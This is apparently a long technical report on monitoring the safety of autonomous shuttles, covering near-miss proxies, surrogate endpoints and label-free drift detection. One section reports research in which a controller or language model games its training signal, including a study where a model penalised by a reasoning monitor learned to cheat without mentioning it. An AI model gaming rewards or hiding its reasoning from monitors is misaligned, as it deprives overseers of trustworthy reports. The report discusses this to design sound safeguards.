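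The same steepness makes the estimated probability sensitive to small changes in the fitted parameters. If the scale is 0.30 instead of 0.35, the largest possible excess is exactly 1.5 seconds and the formula gives contact a probability of zero. If the shape is −0.15 instead of −0.2, contact becomes 17 times as likely. For a fit to 1,000 encounters, the standard large-sample formula for uncertainty gives a 95% interval for the probability of contact from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500. An operator could not base a claim of safety on an estimate this uncertain.

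Measurement error can also make the estimated probability of contact too low. If the perception software overstates every time to collision by 0.05 seconds, vehicles touch when the measured value is still 0.05 seconds, and the true probability of contact is 2.5 times the estimate.

Refitting with a stricter threshold is a useful check. If the model is right, a threshold of 1.0 second should give the same shape of −0.2 and a scale of 0.25, and the extrapolation to contact should not change. If the shape changes with the threshold, the extrapolation is unreliable. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, consider this approach so sensitive to the threshold that they use another, called *block maxima*. It divides the data into blocks, such as stretches of time or pairs of vehicles, keeps the most dangerous value in each and fits a related distribution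 to those values. The analyst then has to choose the blocks instead of a threshold.

Both methods assume that accidents are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a shuttle brakes a little too late, but not when it overlooks a pedestrian, because the encounters in which it braked contain no information about an encounter in which it fails to notice someone.

### What validation studies found

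Cavadas and colleagues had an unusually good test because their accidents happened in a driving simulator. A hundred drivers completed 1,287 passing manoeuvres on simulated two-lane roads, and nine ended in head-on collisions. In 463 other passes, the driver came within 1.5 seconds of the oncoming vehicle. Collisions were therefore 9 of the 472 passes that were at least this close, or 1.91%. The researchers fitted extreme value models to the 463 passes without using the collisions, and their best models predicted between 1.95% and 2.02%.

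The match is close, but it rests on only nine collisions. The 95% interval around the observed share runs from 0.67% to 3.14%, so a prediction half as large would also have fallen inside it. The extrapolation was also short, ending at a probability of about 1 in 50. The example above ends at 1 in 17,000, where small errors in the shape distort the estimate far more. For rear-end collisions, the models predicted about 0.33% against an observed 0.40%, which came from just two collisions. Cavadas and colleagues also chose how to prepare those data partly because the choice improved the prediction, so the rear-end result is weaker evidence.

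Real roads rarely allow even this. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied the block method to sensor data that Waymo had collected and released, from six places in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recorded segment lasted 20 seconds. They treated each pair of vehicles on a conflicting course as one block, which gave them between 45 and 108 values per site. Waymo had removed exact locations and dates from the data, so they could not look up how many crashes had happened there. They compared predicted with observed near misses at increasingly severe levels instead. These are the totals over all six sites:

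| Near misses closer than | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 |

The model overestimated by 10% at the mildest of these levels and by more than a factor of two at the most severe, although the last row is based on only two events. Its errors grew as events came closer to contact, where the operator needs the estimate most.

The shape parameter was also unstable. For the two Phoenix sites, Anis and colleagues estimated it at −0.55 with a simple model and at 0.02 with a model that accounted for the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. Changing only the shape in the simple model from −0.55 to 0.02 raises the probability of contact per pair from roughly 1 in 2,000 to about 15%. The second model fitted the data better, but that shows only that it describes the observed near misses better.

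The later study, by Anis, Zhou and Lord, covered 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami and reported scores between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures how reliably the model gives more dangerous cases a higher risk. It would stay the same if every estimated risk were ten times too high. The estimated risk was the chance of falling below a critical time to collision, so the study did not test how that chance relates to actual crashes.

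In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether simulated near misses could predict real crashes. They simulated five signal-controlled junctions in Leeds, England, for an hour at a time, using both a conventional rule-based model of drivers and a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They fitted generalised Pareto tails to the near misses to predict crashes, then compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. The learned model's predictions were in line with the records. The rule-based model's near misses did not permit meaningful predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to not having calibrated the model to these junctions.

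Agreement with the crash records is a weak test when a site has few crashes, because the true rate is so uncertain. At a junction with three crashes in three years, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9. Liu and colleagues also found that the number of crashes in the learned simulation predicted the real crash rate poorly. The training data contained many close encounters but almost no crashes, so the simulator reproduced only the close encounters realistically. A shuttle operator who judges a new update by counting simulated collisions may have the same problem.

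Salah, Li and Wang reviewed 56 sources on proxy measures in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) and concluded that no single measure is valid in every situation. Time to collision along a single line suits one vehicle following another, but it can be off by about 20% compared with a calculation that allows for turning and crossing, even when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. They also warn that tracking software tends to lose or confuse vehicles where two are negotiating which goes first, which is where near misses happen. The review did not formally grade the quality of its sources, so it is better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how large the errors are. Abdel-Aty and colleagues similarly call for validating measures separately for each kind of traffic, road layout and conflict.

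*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is roughly right that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk, partly because many encounters closer than 1.5 seconds end safely. For the shuttles, this favours comparing severity between months over publishing an estimated collision rate. But that comparison assumes the link between severity and accidents was the same in both months, which may not hold after a controller update.

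### Lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drugs meant to prevent deaths years later, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner. In road safety, Li and colleagues cite a definition of leading measures as "proxy measures of driving behaviors correlated to safety outcomes". Medicine also used to accept surrogates because they correlated with the outcome, and one trial did much to end that practice.

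Heart-attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than those who do not, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It admitted only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats, which were the surrogate for risk of death. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

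Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that don't involve the surrogate. It can also happen when something else, such as underlying heart damage, causes both the irregular beats and the deaths, so suppressing the beats doesn't remove the cause of the deaths.

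A shuttle update could do the same. Suppose a new version brakes abruptly whenever anything ahead might come within 1.5 seconds. Near misses fall from 4,000 to 2,000 a year, and the injury collisions that develop from them fall from four to two. But the abrupt braking also causes three injury collisions a year in which a vehicle hits a shuttle from behind, and the forward sensors don't record these as near misses. Injury collisions therefore rise from four to five a year while recorded near misses fall by half.

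In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to satisfy. A test that finds no effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. The central condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. With $S$ for the surrogate, $Y$ for the outcome and $Z$ for the treatment,

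$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

For the shuttles, $Z$ is the controller version and $S$ records whether an hour contains a near miss. The condition requires that near misses become accidents equally often under every version, and that hours without near misses are equally safe under every version. The abrupt-braking update violates the second requirement.

Prentice's condition is hard to confirm because the evidence for it is a failure to find a difference between versions, and with four collisions a year an operator could easily miss a real one. Medical statisticians therefore also check, across many trials, whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. The shuttle operator could treat past updates as trials. A single weekly update has far too few collisions, so the operator would have to group updates by what they changed and use minor contacts as the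 outcome. Even a good result would support the proxy only for the kinds of update already tried. The proxy may fail for a new way of braking, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for the next.

### When the controller learns from the proxy

An update like the abrupt-braking one might be rare if engineers change the controller for other reasons and only watch the near misses. It becomes likely if training rewards the controller for having few near misses. Training then searches many driving policies for the one with the best score, and a policy can score well by being safer or by weakening the link between near misses and accidents. An update that keeps longer gaps might reduce near misses to 3,000 and collisions to three. The abrupt-braking update scores better because it reduces near misses to 2,000, even though it raises collisions to five.

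Choosing the candidate with the best score exaggerates the improvement, even when no candidate behaves perversely. Suppose scores differ partly because some candidates are safer and partly for unrelated reasons, and that the two parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then, on average, only half of the winner's apparent advantage over a typical candidate is real.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a proxy diverges from the true goal during training. They trained language models to score well on a learned proxy and checked the results against a separate "gold" scorer that stood in for the true goal. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Text generation is very different from driving, but the experiment depends on little that is specific to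 text. It suggests that if a proxy tracked safety well at the start of training, that is no evidence that it still does at the end.

The operator can protect against this by keeping at least one signal out of training. For example, the shuttles could learn from the forward sensors' near-miss count while the operator monitors the time to collision for vehicles behind, or encounters filmed by roadside cameras. If the rewarded signal improves and the held-out one does not, the controller has probably learned to improve the signal without driving more safely. With the abrupt-braking update, near misses ahead would halve and close approaches from behind would rise.

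Baker and colleagues found a reason to keep monitoring separate from training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their monitor detected cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When they also penalised the model in training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without writing about it, and the monitor became much less useful.

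The drawback of holding a signal out is that the controller cannot learn from it. The operator also has to choose a signal that does not share the rewarded signal's weaknesses. If both come from the same camera, a policy that exploits the camera's blind spot will score better on both.

Repeated use can make a held-out signal unreliable even if the signal never enters the reward. Suppose the operator rejects any update that makes the held-out signal worse, and a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing this check by luck. If the training process produces ten harmful candidates in a row, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The operator should therefore record how many candidates it tried before one passed, and should check that candidate again on new driving data that was not used to select it.

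## Estimating the error rate of decisions without labels

Besides tracking near misses and stopping distances, an operator can try to estimate how often the controller's learned part misjudges a situation, using inputs that have no labels yet. All methods for this must assume something about the kind of change that has happened, because inputs alone do not determine an error rate.

### What counts as an error

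In the earlier pedestrian example, a shuttle is wrong if it judges a crossing clear when someone is about to step out (a miss) or brakes when nobody is. In the reference period there were 20 misses and 90 needless stops per 1,000 crossings, so 11% of its judgements were wrong.

When high readings became more common, the error rate rose to 13%, with 60 misses (unsafe states that the controller judged safe), if more people were stepping out, and to 18.1%, with 17 misses, if the readings meant the same as before. The second case was safer despite its higher error rate, because it had fewer misses. A safety monitor should therefore count only misses, or at least give them far more weight than other errors.

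Some learned components estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, so their errors vary in size. The operator has to decide how large an error matters and in which direction. Overestimating the gap by two metres is dangerous, while underestimating it by the same amount only slows the shuttle.

Even a perfect estimate of the miss rate would be only another proxy for the risk of injury, because almost every miss ends harmlessly. Like a near-miss count, it tracks that risk only while the share of misses that end in injury stays the same.

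### Confidence, margins and mimicry

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method of estimating accuracy works under every shift, proposed one that uses these scores, called *average thresholded confidence*. The operator sets a cut-off on labelled reference data so that the number of scores below it equals the number of errors. If the classifier was wrong on 110 of 1,000 crossings, the cut-off is set so that 110 scores fall below it. If 150 of the next 1,000 crossings score below that cut-off, the estimated error rate is 15%. The low-scoring crossings need not be the ones the classifier got wrong, as long as the number of low scores rises and falls with the number of errors.

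MD3, a detector by Sethi and Kantardzic, tracks the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's margin, the band around its decision boundary where a small change would flip the answer. When that share moves unusually far from its normal value, MD3 requests labels to check whether accuracy has fallen. STUDD trains a second model, the student, to copy the answers of the deployed model, the teacher. Because the teacher's answer is always available, an ordinary error-rate detector such as ADWIN can monitor the student's copying mistakes without waiting for labels.

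These signals rise when inputs become ambiguous or unfamiliar, which often but not always coincides with more errors. A classifier that mistakes a pedestrian in dark clothing for part of a hedge may be very confident that the crossing is clear. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison in which uncertainty estimates from every method tested consistently got worse as inputs moved away from the training data, which is when a monitor most needs them.

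### Disagreement tests

Ginsberg and colleagues' test, *Detectron*, checks whether other models that fit the training data as well as the deployed classifier can give different answers on new inputs. It does not rely on the classifier's confidence. Equally good models should agree wherever the training data determine the right answer, so if they can disagree, the deployed classifier may be wrong.

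Detectron searches for such models in five steps:

1. Take a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs, for example 20 crossings.
2. Train another classifier of the same kind as the deployed one. It has to fit the labelled training data and, as far as that allows, contradict the deployed classifier on the 20 new inputs.
3. Set aside the inputs on which it managed to disagree and train another classifier to disagree on the rest, up to five classifiers in all. Record the share of the 20 inputs on which any of them disagreed.
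4. Before deployment, do the same with 100 random batches of 20 inputs from the reference period, to learn how much disagreement arises when nothing has changed.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of the reference batches.

The weights in the second step ensure that fitting the training data comes first. Each correct answer on the training data counts for 1, and each disagreement on a new input counts for 1/21. Disagreeing on all 20 new inputs therefore adds only 20/21, which is less than the loss from getting one training answer wrong. Training also stops early if accuracy on held-out reference data falls by more than 5%.

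A second version of Detectron averages the classifiers' predicted probabilities for each input and computes the entropy of that average, which measures how undecided it is. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entropies of old and new inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend the entropy version for detecting as many shifts as possible, and the disagreement version when the user wants a number that is easy to interpret.

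Detectron assumes covariate shift, meaning that P(Y|X) stays the same. It can also miss a harmful shift if the deployed model's class is too simple, because that class may contain no model flexible enough to disagree with the deployed one. Calibration takes considerable compute because it trains up to 500 classifiers, although each starts from the deployed model and so needs only a few rounds of training. The shuttle operator would have to repeat this calibration for every weekly update.

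*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a successor that needs less computation. D3M replaces the fixed last layer of a neural network with one that yields a probability distribution over outputs, so the network can generate many slightly different sets of answers to the same inputs. To calibrate it, the operator draws 1,000 batches from held-out reference data. For each batch, D3M generates 5,000 sets of answers, measures the share of answers in each set that differ from the network's standard answers, and records the largest share. During deployment, it computes the same maximum for each new batch. For example, if the maximum exceeds 7 out of 20 in only one reference batch in ten, a maximum of 9 out of 20 in a new batch raises an alarm at the 10% level.

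D3M trains nothing after deployment and needs no access to the training data, which matters when those data are medical records or too large to store on a vehicle. Its theoretical guarantee again assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. D3M compares the maximum disagreement on new inputs with the maximum on old ones, so if the old maximum was already high, a harmful shift may not raise it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest starting with a more accurate classifier to address this.

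This table shows how often each test detected a harmful shift from 10 and from 50 unlabelled inputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of newly collected photographs for an image classifier, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the heart-disease data come from patients in other hospitals.

| Detected from 10 / 50 inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
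|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37% / 83% | 35% / 92% | 40% / 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 97% / 96% | 97% / 100% | 89% / 99% |
| Heart disease | 24% / 82% | 45% / 100% | 38% / 69% |

With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets. However, the comparison with other methods favors D3M, because it was allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, while Nguyen and colleagues' figures for the competing methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which did better than D3M on the heart-disease data at every batch size in the table. D3M is also sensitive to its settings, and its results varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on fresh reference data, and counted only those runs. A shuttle operator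 could apply the same filter before each release, since it requires no new labels.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on older admissions and ran it on later six-month periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days, and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. This is a better test than the three benchmarks because it includes a harmless shift, though only one.

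### Disagreement when the classifier is still right

Disagreement tests can raise false alarms after harmless shifts because models that fit the training data equally well may differ on new inputs even where the deployed classifier is correct. Suppose the shuttles' training data contain few crossings beside tram stops, and the fleet starts serving a tram line. Even if the deployed classifier handles these crossings perfectly, a second classifier can give different answers there without losing accuracy on the training data, and the test then raises an alarm.

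In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) compared their method with Detectron on 10,200 shifts in US health-survey data. They created the shifts by leaving groups of people out of the training set and bringing them back later. With 2,000 or more new inputs, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40% to 74%, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

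The first 1,300 inputs in each stream contained no shift, yet Detectron raised an alarm on 1,126 (66%) of 1,700 batches of 100 inputs taken from them. Its calibration is supposed to keep such alarms to about 5%. The gap suggests that something in the set-up did not match the calibration, so the 60% figure may overstate how often harmless shifts set off Detectron, but the tram-stop problem remains whatever the exact rate.

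### An alarm rule for when labels are available

Amoukou and colleagues adapt a rule by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses true labels. The rule compares the running risk after deployment with the risk on labelled reference data, known as the *source risk*. Neither risk is known exactly, so the rule uses a bound on each.

The operator computes an ordinary upper confidence bound $\hat U$ on the source risk from a fixed labelled sample. The running risk is harder to bound because the operator checks it again every time a label arrives. A standard 90% bound is wrong at most 10% of the time if the operator checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, a standard bound recomputed as data arrived was wrong at least once in far more than 10% of runs, because every check is another chance to be wrong. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee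 but widens the bounds, which makes drift harder to detect.

A *confidence sequence* solves this. It is a series of bounds $\hat L_1, \hat L_2, \dots$, one after each labelled decision, constructed so that all of them hold at the same time with a stated probability. The rule raises an alarm at the first time $t$ when

$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon_{tol},$$

where the tolerance $\varepsilon_{tol}$ is the largest increase in risk that the operator is willing to ignore. A false alarm requires either that $\hat U$ is below the true source risk or that some $\hat L_t$ is above the true running risk. If each has a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring lasts and however the data change.

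For the shuttles, suppose reviewers checked 10,000 crossings before launch and found 200 misses. The estimated miss rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 2.3%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the rule raises an alarm once the lower bound on the running average miss rate exceeds 3.3%. If the miss rate is 6% from the first day, the best possible lower bound exceeds 3.3% after about 400 labelled crossings. If the rate is 2% for the first 10,000 crossings and then jumps to 6%, the running average takes about another 4,800 crossings to reach 3.3%, and the lower bound takes longer.

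Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a probability $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for the first one is at least $1/\delta$ intervals. With a fixed alarm level, a new test every day and $\delta = 1/3650$, the average wait is at least ten years. With this stricter $\delta$, detecting a 6% rate takes about 900 labelled crossings from the day the change begins, up from about 400.

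One of their experiments shows the value of measuring risk instead of judging a shift by eye. They distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving and slightly deforming the digit looked least serious to a person, but was the only distortion that consistently raised the network's error by more than the tolerance.

### Replacing the labels with an error estimator

When labels for recent decisions are not available, an operator can use an *error estimator*, a second model trained to predict from the input how wrong the first one is likely to be. This may be easier than the original task, because the estimator only has to recognise the kinds of situation in which the first model tends to make large errors. It needs labelled examples that the first model did not train on, because the first model's errors on its own training data are unrealistically small.

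The simplest approach is to use the estimator's predictions in place of the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule. Amoukou and colleagues found this unreliable because the estimators were poor. In their main experiments, the predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. But a poor estimator may still rank most decisions correctly, so Amoukou and colleagues use it only to separate high-error decisions from the rest.

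Calibration uses labelled reference data that neither model has trained on. The operator tries many cut-offs on the estimator's score and, if errors are graded, many definitions of a high error. Errors that are not graded, such as a missed pedestrian, need no such definition. The operator keeps the combination that catches the largest share of high errors while at most 20% of the flagged decisions are false flags.

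Suppose that in 1,000 reference crossings the estimator flags 15, of which 12 are among the 20 misses and 3 are correct judgements. During operation the operator sees only how many crossings the estimator flags. To get from flags to errors, Amoukou and colleagues use two inequalities, with $P_0$ for the reference period and $P_t$ for the average since monitoring began:

$$P_t(\text{error}) \;\ge\; P_t(\text{flag}) - P_t(\text{flag, no error}) \;\ge\; P_t(\text{flag}) - P_0(\text{flag, no error}).$$

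The classifier makes at least as many errors as the estimator correctly flags. Estimating that number without labels requires the assumption that false flags are no more common in operation than they were in the reference period. If the estimator now flags 45 crossings per 1,000, at most 3 of those flags are false under this assumption, so the classifier misses at least 42 crossings. It used to miss 20, so it has become worse. The full method adds statistical margins, using a confidence sequence for the flagged share. Under the same assumption, its false-alarm probability has the same kind of limit as in the labelled version.

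This comparison with all 20 earlier misses is cautious because it does not count current misses that the estimator fails to flag. If flags rise only to 20 per 1,000, they imply at least 17 misses, which is too few to raise an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues therefore also compare the 17 with the 12 misses that the estimator flagged in the reference period, which does raise an alarm. Unlike an alarm from the first comparison, this one does not prove that misses have increased, because the total could still be 20 if the number the estimator overlooks has fallen from 8 to 3. All the results below come from this more sensitive comparison.

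### How well the error estimator worked

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 7,273 artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They measured *power*, the share of harmful shifts that lead to an alarm, and the *false discovery proportion*, the share of alarms that are false. Tracking the share of flagged decisions gave a power of 0.83 and a false discovery proportion of 0.11. Feeding the estimated errors directly into the rule gave a power of 0.67 and a false discovery proportion of 0.41.

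The gap in false discoveries is partly due to the scoring. A shift counted as harmful for a method if the same method with true labels would have raised an alarm, which made about 3,000 shifts harmful for the flag-based method and about 1,200 for the direct one. When fewer shifts are harmful, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, even if the method is no more likely to raise an alarm on a harmless shift. Together, these totals and the published averages imply that the flag-based method raised an alarm on roughly 7% of harmless shifts and the direct one on roughly 9%.

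Suppose one in 50 of the shuttles' weekly changes is harmful and the flag-based method performs as it did here. In 50 weeks, an operator would get about 3.4 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

They also tested on natural shifts in US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to records from the other states for each year from 2014 to 2018.

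| | Power | False discovery proportion | Average position of the alarm (shift begins at 3,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged decisions | 0.48 | 0.019 | 3,727 |
| Mean estimated error | 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,945 |

Alarms from the flag-based method were almost always right and came about 430 records after the shift, but the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, since the experiment counted any increase in error as harmful. Even so, a week without an alarm would be weak evidence that the shuttles' classifier is as good as it was.

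### When false flags become more common

The assumption about false flags can fail even when the estimator works as well as before. Suppose it mainly flags dark, wet crossings, and their number triples in autumn. Flags rise from 15 to 45 per 1,000. If four in five are still real misses, there are 36 misses and 9 false flags, and the assumption allows only 3 false flags. The alarm is still right because 36 is well above 20, but the calculated minimum of 42 is too high.

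The estimate would be wrong if a software update had since improved the classifier's handling of dark, wet crossings. The old estimator would keep flagging them, nearly all of its flags would now be false, and the operator would get an alarm even though the classifier had improved.

Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against the true labels and found that it held in about half of their shifts. In the other half, the share of false flags usually rose by less than 0.01, which they consider negligible. That is reasonable for a model that is wrong on a fifth of its decisions. For the shuttles, though, 0.01 is 10 crossings per 1,000, or half the miss rate. An operator could subtract 0.01 from the lower bound, which restores the guarantee if the true increase is no larger, but misses would then have to rise further to trigger an alarm.

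### Safety classifiers for chatbots

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate errors in the classifiers that check a chatbot's replies and block unsafe ones. They use a *linear probe*, a small model that takes the classifier's internal state as input instead of the original text. The probe predicts whether the classifier's verdict conflicts with the chatbot operator's safety policy, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. The training labels came from a language model that applied the written policy.

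They train separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because the two go wrong in different ways, as the shuttles' "clear" and "brake" judgements do. Suppose that at a certain score 5% of "safe" verdicts and 25% of "unsafe" ones are wrong, and both are equally common. A single probe with a single calibration would give an error rate of 15% for both, which is too high for the "safe" verdicts and too low for the "unsafe" ones. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

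Sandoval and Topcu also compared their probes with versions that read only the classifier's confidence score. The score-only versions caught 9 to 49 percentage points fewer of the unsafe replies that the classifier had let through. The classifier had confidently labeled many of those replies "safe", so the score gave little sign of a mistake. For a shuttle, this suggests training the error estimator on the perception network's internal state, if the supplier allows access to it.

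To detect drift, Sandoval and Topcu count how often the estimated chance of error is high, separately for each verdict, and raise an alarm when a count stays above its normal level. They tested this with ten categories of harmful content that the probes had not been trained on. Each test began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. It raised a false alarm on 14 of 90 streams without drift, within the 30% the researchers had allowed.

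A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores, which doesn't estimate error, did almost as well. It also detected all 100 changes, at a typical share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on the 90 streams. The error estimator detected changes about 1,200 items sooner but raised 14 false alarms. All the natural categories led to more missed unsafe replies, and no stream contained a harmless shift, so the experiment doesn't show whether either monitor can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The experiment also used simulated drift and a single classifier.

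### Changes that leave the estimate unmoved

Real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged does not affect any of these estimates. If pedestrians learn that the shuttles always give way and step out more boldly from the same places on the kerb, the miss rate can double while the confidence scores, the disagreement among models and the share of flagged crossings stay the same. Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, because it limits false alarms but does not ensure detection.

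Updates to the controller cause a different problem, because an error estimator is trained on one version's mistakes and the next version makes different ones. With weekly updates and late labels, even the newest labelled mistakes come from a version no longer in use. For perception, the operator can avoid this by running each new version on old recordings for which reviewers have already established whether a person stepped out, then training a new estimator on that version's mistakes. This method is less reliable for the choice of speed or gap, because the recordings show only what happened after the old version's choice.

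Late labels can also bias the estimator. In fraud detection, the setting of *PRODEM* (2025), labels arrive one to six months after the transaction. An estimator trained on last month's transactions would count undiscovered fraud as correct approvals and so underestimate the classifier's error rate. Training only on transactions older than six months makes the labels nearly complete but leaves out the newest kinds of fraud. Injuries that shuttle passengers report weeks later create the same problem.

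As with an input test, the operator can try an estimator on its own past data before relying on it. The operator leaves last winter out of the training and calibration data, runs the estimator on that winter's crossings, and compares the flags with the labels that have since arrived. If misses doubled that winter but the flags hardly changed, the estimator would have failed to detect the increase, and there is little reason to trust it next winter.

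## Spending a small budget of true labels

An operator can test an error estimator only on decisions that have a true label, meaning that someone has established the true outcome. Some labels come from reports the operator receives anyway, such as collision reports, and the operator has to pay for the rest. The *label budget* is the share of decisions the operator can afford to label. If the shuttles pass a million crossings a week and a reviewer takes two minutes to check each one, checking 2,000 crossings, or 0.2% of the week's total, takes about 67 hours.

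### Four ways to buy a label

The cheapest label usually comes from a person who watches the recording of a crossing and decides whether somebody stepped out and whether the shuttle should have braked. A reviewer who knows that the crossing ended well tends to judge the controller's decision leniently, so the operator can have one person establish what happened and another judge the decision from a recording that stops before the outcome. Sensor misses are harder to correct for. If the camera failed to capture a pedestrian in the dark, the reviewer won't see one either and will agree with the controller's mistake.

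A detailed simulator can replay a recorded situation with a different action, which shows what would have happened if the emergency brake had not activated. But if the real shuttle's tyres have worn and it needs 11 metres to stop where the simulated shuttle needs 10, the simulator will label some dangerous decisions as safe, and this bias grows as the tyres wear further. The operator should therefore update the simulator with recently measured stopping distances before using it to look for drift.

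Physical inspection directly measures the state of a part, such as the tread on a tyre or the alignment of a distance sensor, but it rarely shows when a fault began. Shuttles that come to the depot because a passenger complained are likely to be in worse condition than the rest, so the operator should estimate the fleet's condition only from shuttles picked at random.

In a staged test, engineers create the danger, for example by pulling a dummy pedestrian into the path of a shuttle on a closed track. They know the correct label in advance, and they can spend an afternoon repeating a situation that the fleet meets once in a thousand hours. However, the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of, often in daylight and on a clean surface. If the weekly training includes recordings of the tests, the controller may also learn to avoid dummies without getting better at avoiding people.

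A constant bias in the labels matters less for detecting drift than for claiming that a controller is safe. If reviewers overlook one miss in five, they will report 16 misses when there are 20 and 32 when there are 40, so a doubling is still visible. But if the bias changes, for instance when new reviewers start or the simulator is updated, it can look like drift or hide it. The operator can detect such changes by mixing a few old recordings with known answers into each month's labeling work. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), which presents a method for deciding when to request labels, assumes that expert labels arrive immediately and are correct, but neither is guaranteed for a controller.

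### Checking flagged and unflagged decisions

It seems natural to check a larger share of the decisions that look most dangerous. Suppose an error estimator flags 10,000 of the week's 1,000,000 crossings, and reviewers check random samples of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged crossings. In this method, called *stratified sampling*, each unsafe case found represents its group's size divided by the number checked in that group, which is 10 cases for the flagged group and 990 for the unflagged group.

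| | Crossings | Checked | Found unsafe | Each stands for | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

The estimate is 1,190 unsafe decisions, and 83% of it comes from a single unflagged crossing. If the reviewers had picked a different crossing, the estimate would probably have been 200. If they had found two such crossings, it would have been 2,180. The 95% interval is about 120 to 310 unsafe decisions for the flagged group and 25 to 5,500 for the unflagged group.

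An operator who reviewed only flagged crossings would report 200 unsafe decisions with some precision, without learning that there might be a thousand more. The estimator flags situations like those where the classifier has gone wrong before, so a new kind of mistake is likely to be among the unflagged crossings. Even if 1,000 checks of unflagged crossings found no unsafe decisions, by the rule of three the unsafe rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 2,970 of the 990,000 unflagged crossings.

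Splitting the checks equally was also a poor way to estimate the total. With these rates, it gives a standard error of about 990. Checking 2,000 crossings drawn at random from the whole million would have reduced that to about 770, and the best split, about 90 flagged and 1,910 unflagged, would have reduced it to 730. But the checks on flagged crossings found twenty times as many mistakes as the checks on unflagged ones, and engineers can study those mistakes and use them to train the next estimator. The operator should therefore decide separately how many labels to spend on finding mistakes and how many on measuring the total.

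With so few unsafe cases, reviewer errors matter too. If a reviewer wrongly marks one safe crossing in 1,000 as unsafe, 1,000 checks of a completely safe group will produce one unsafe finding on average, the same number the reviewers found. A second person should check that case before anyone acts on the 990.

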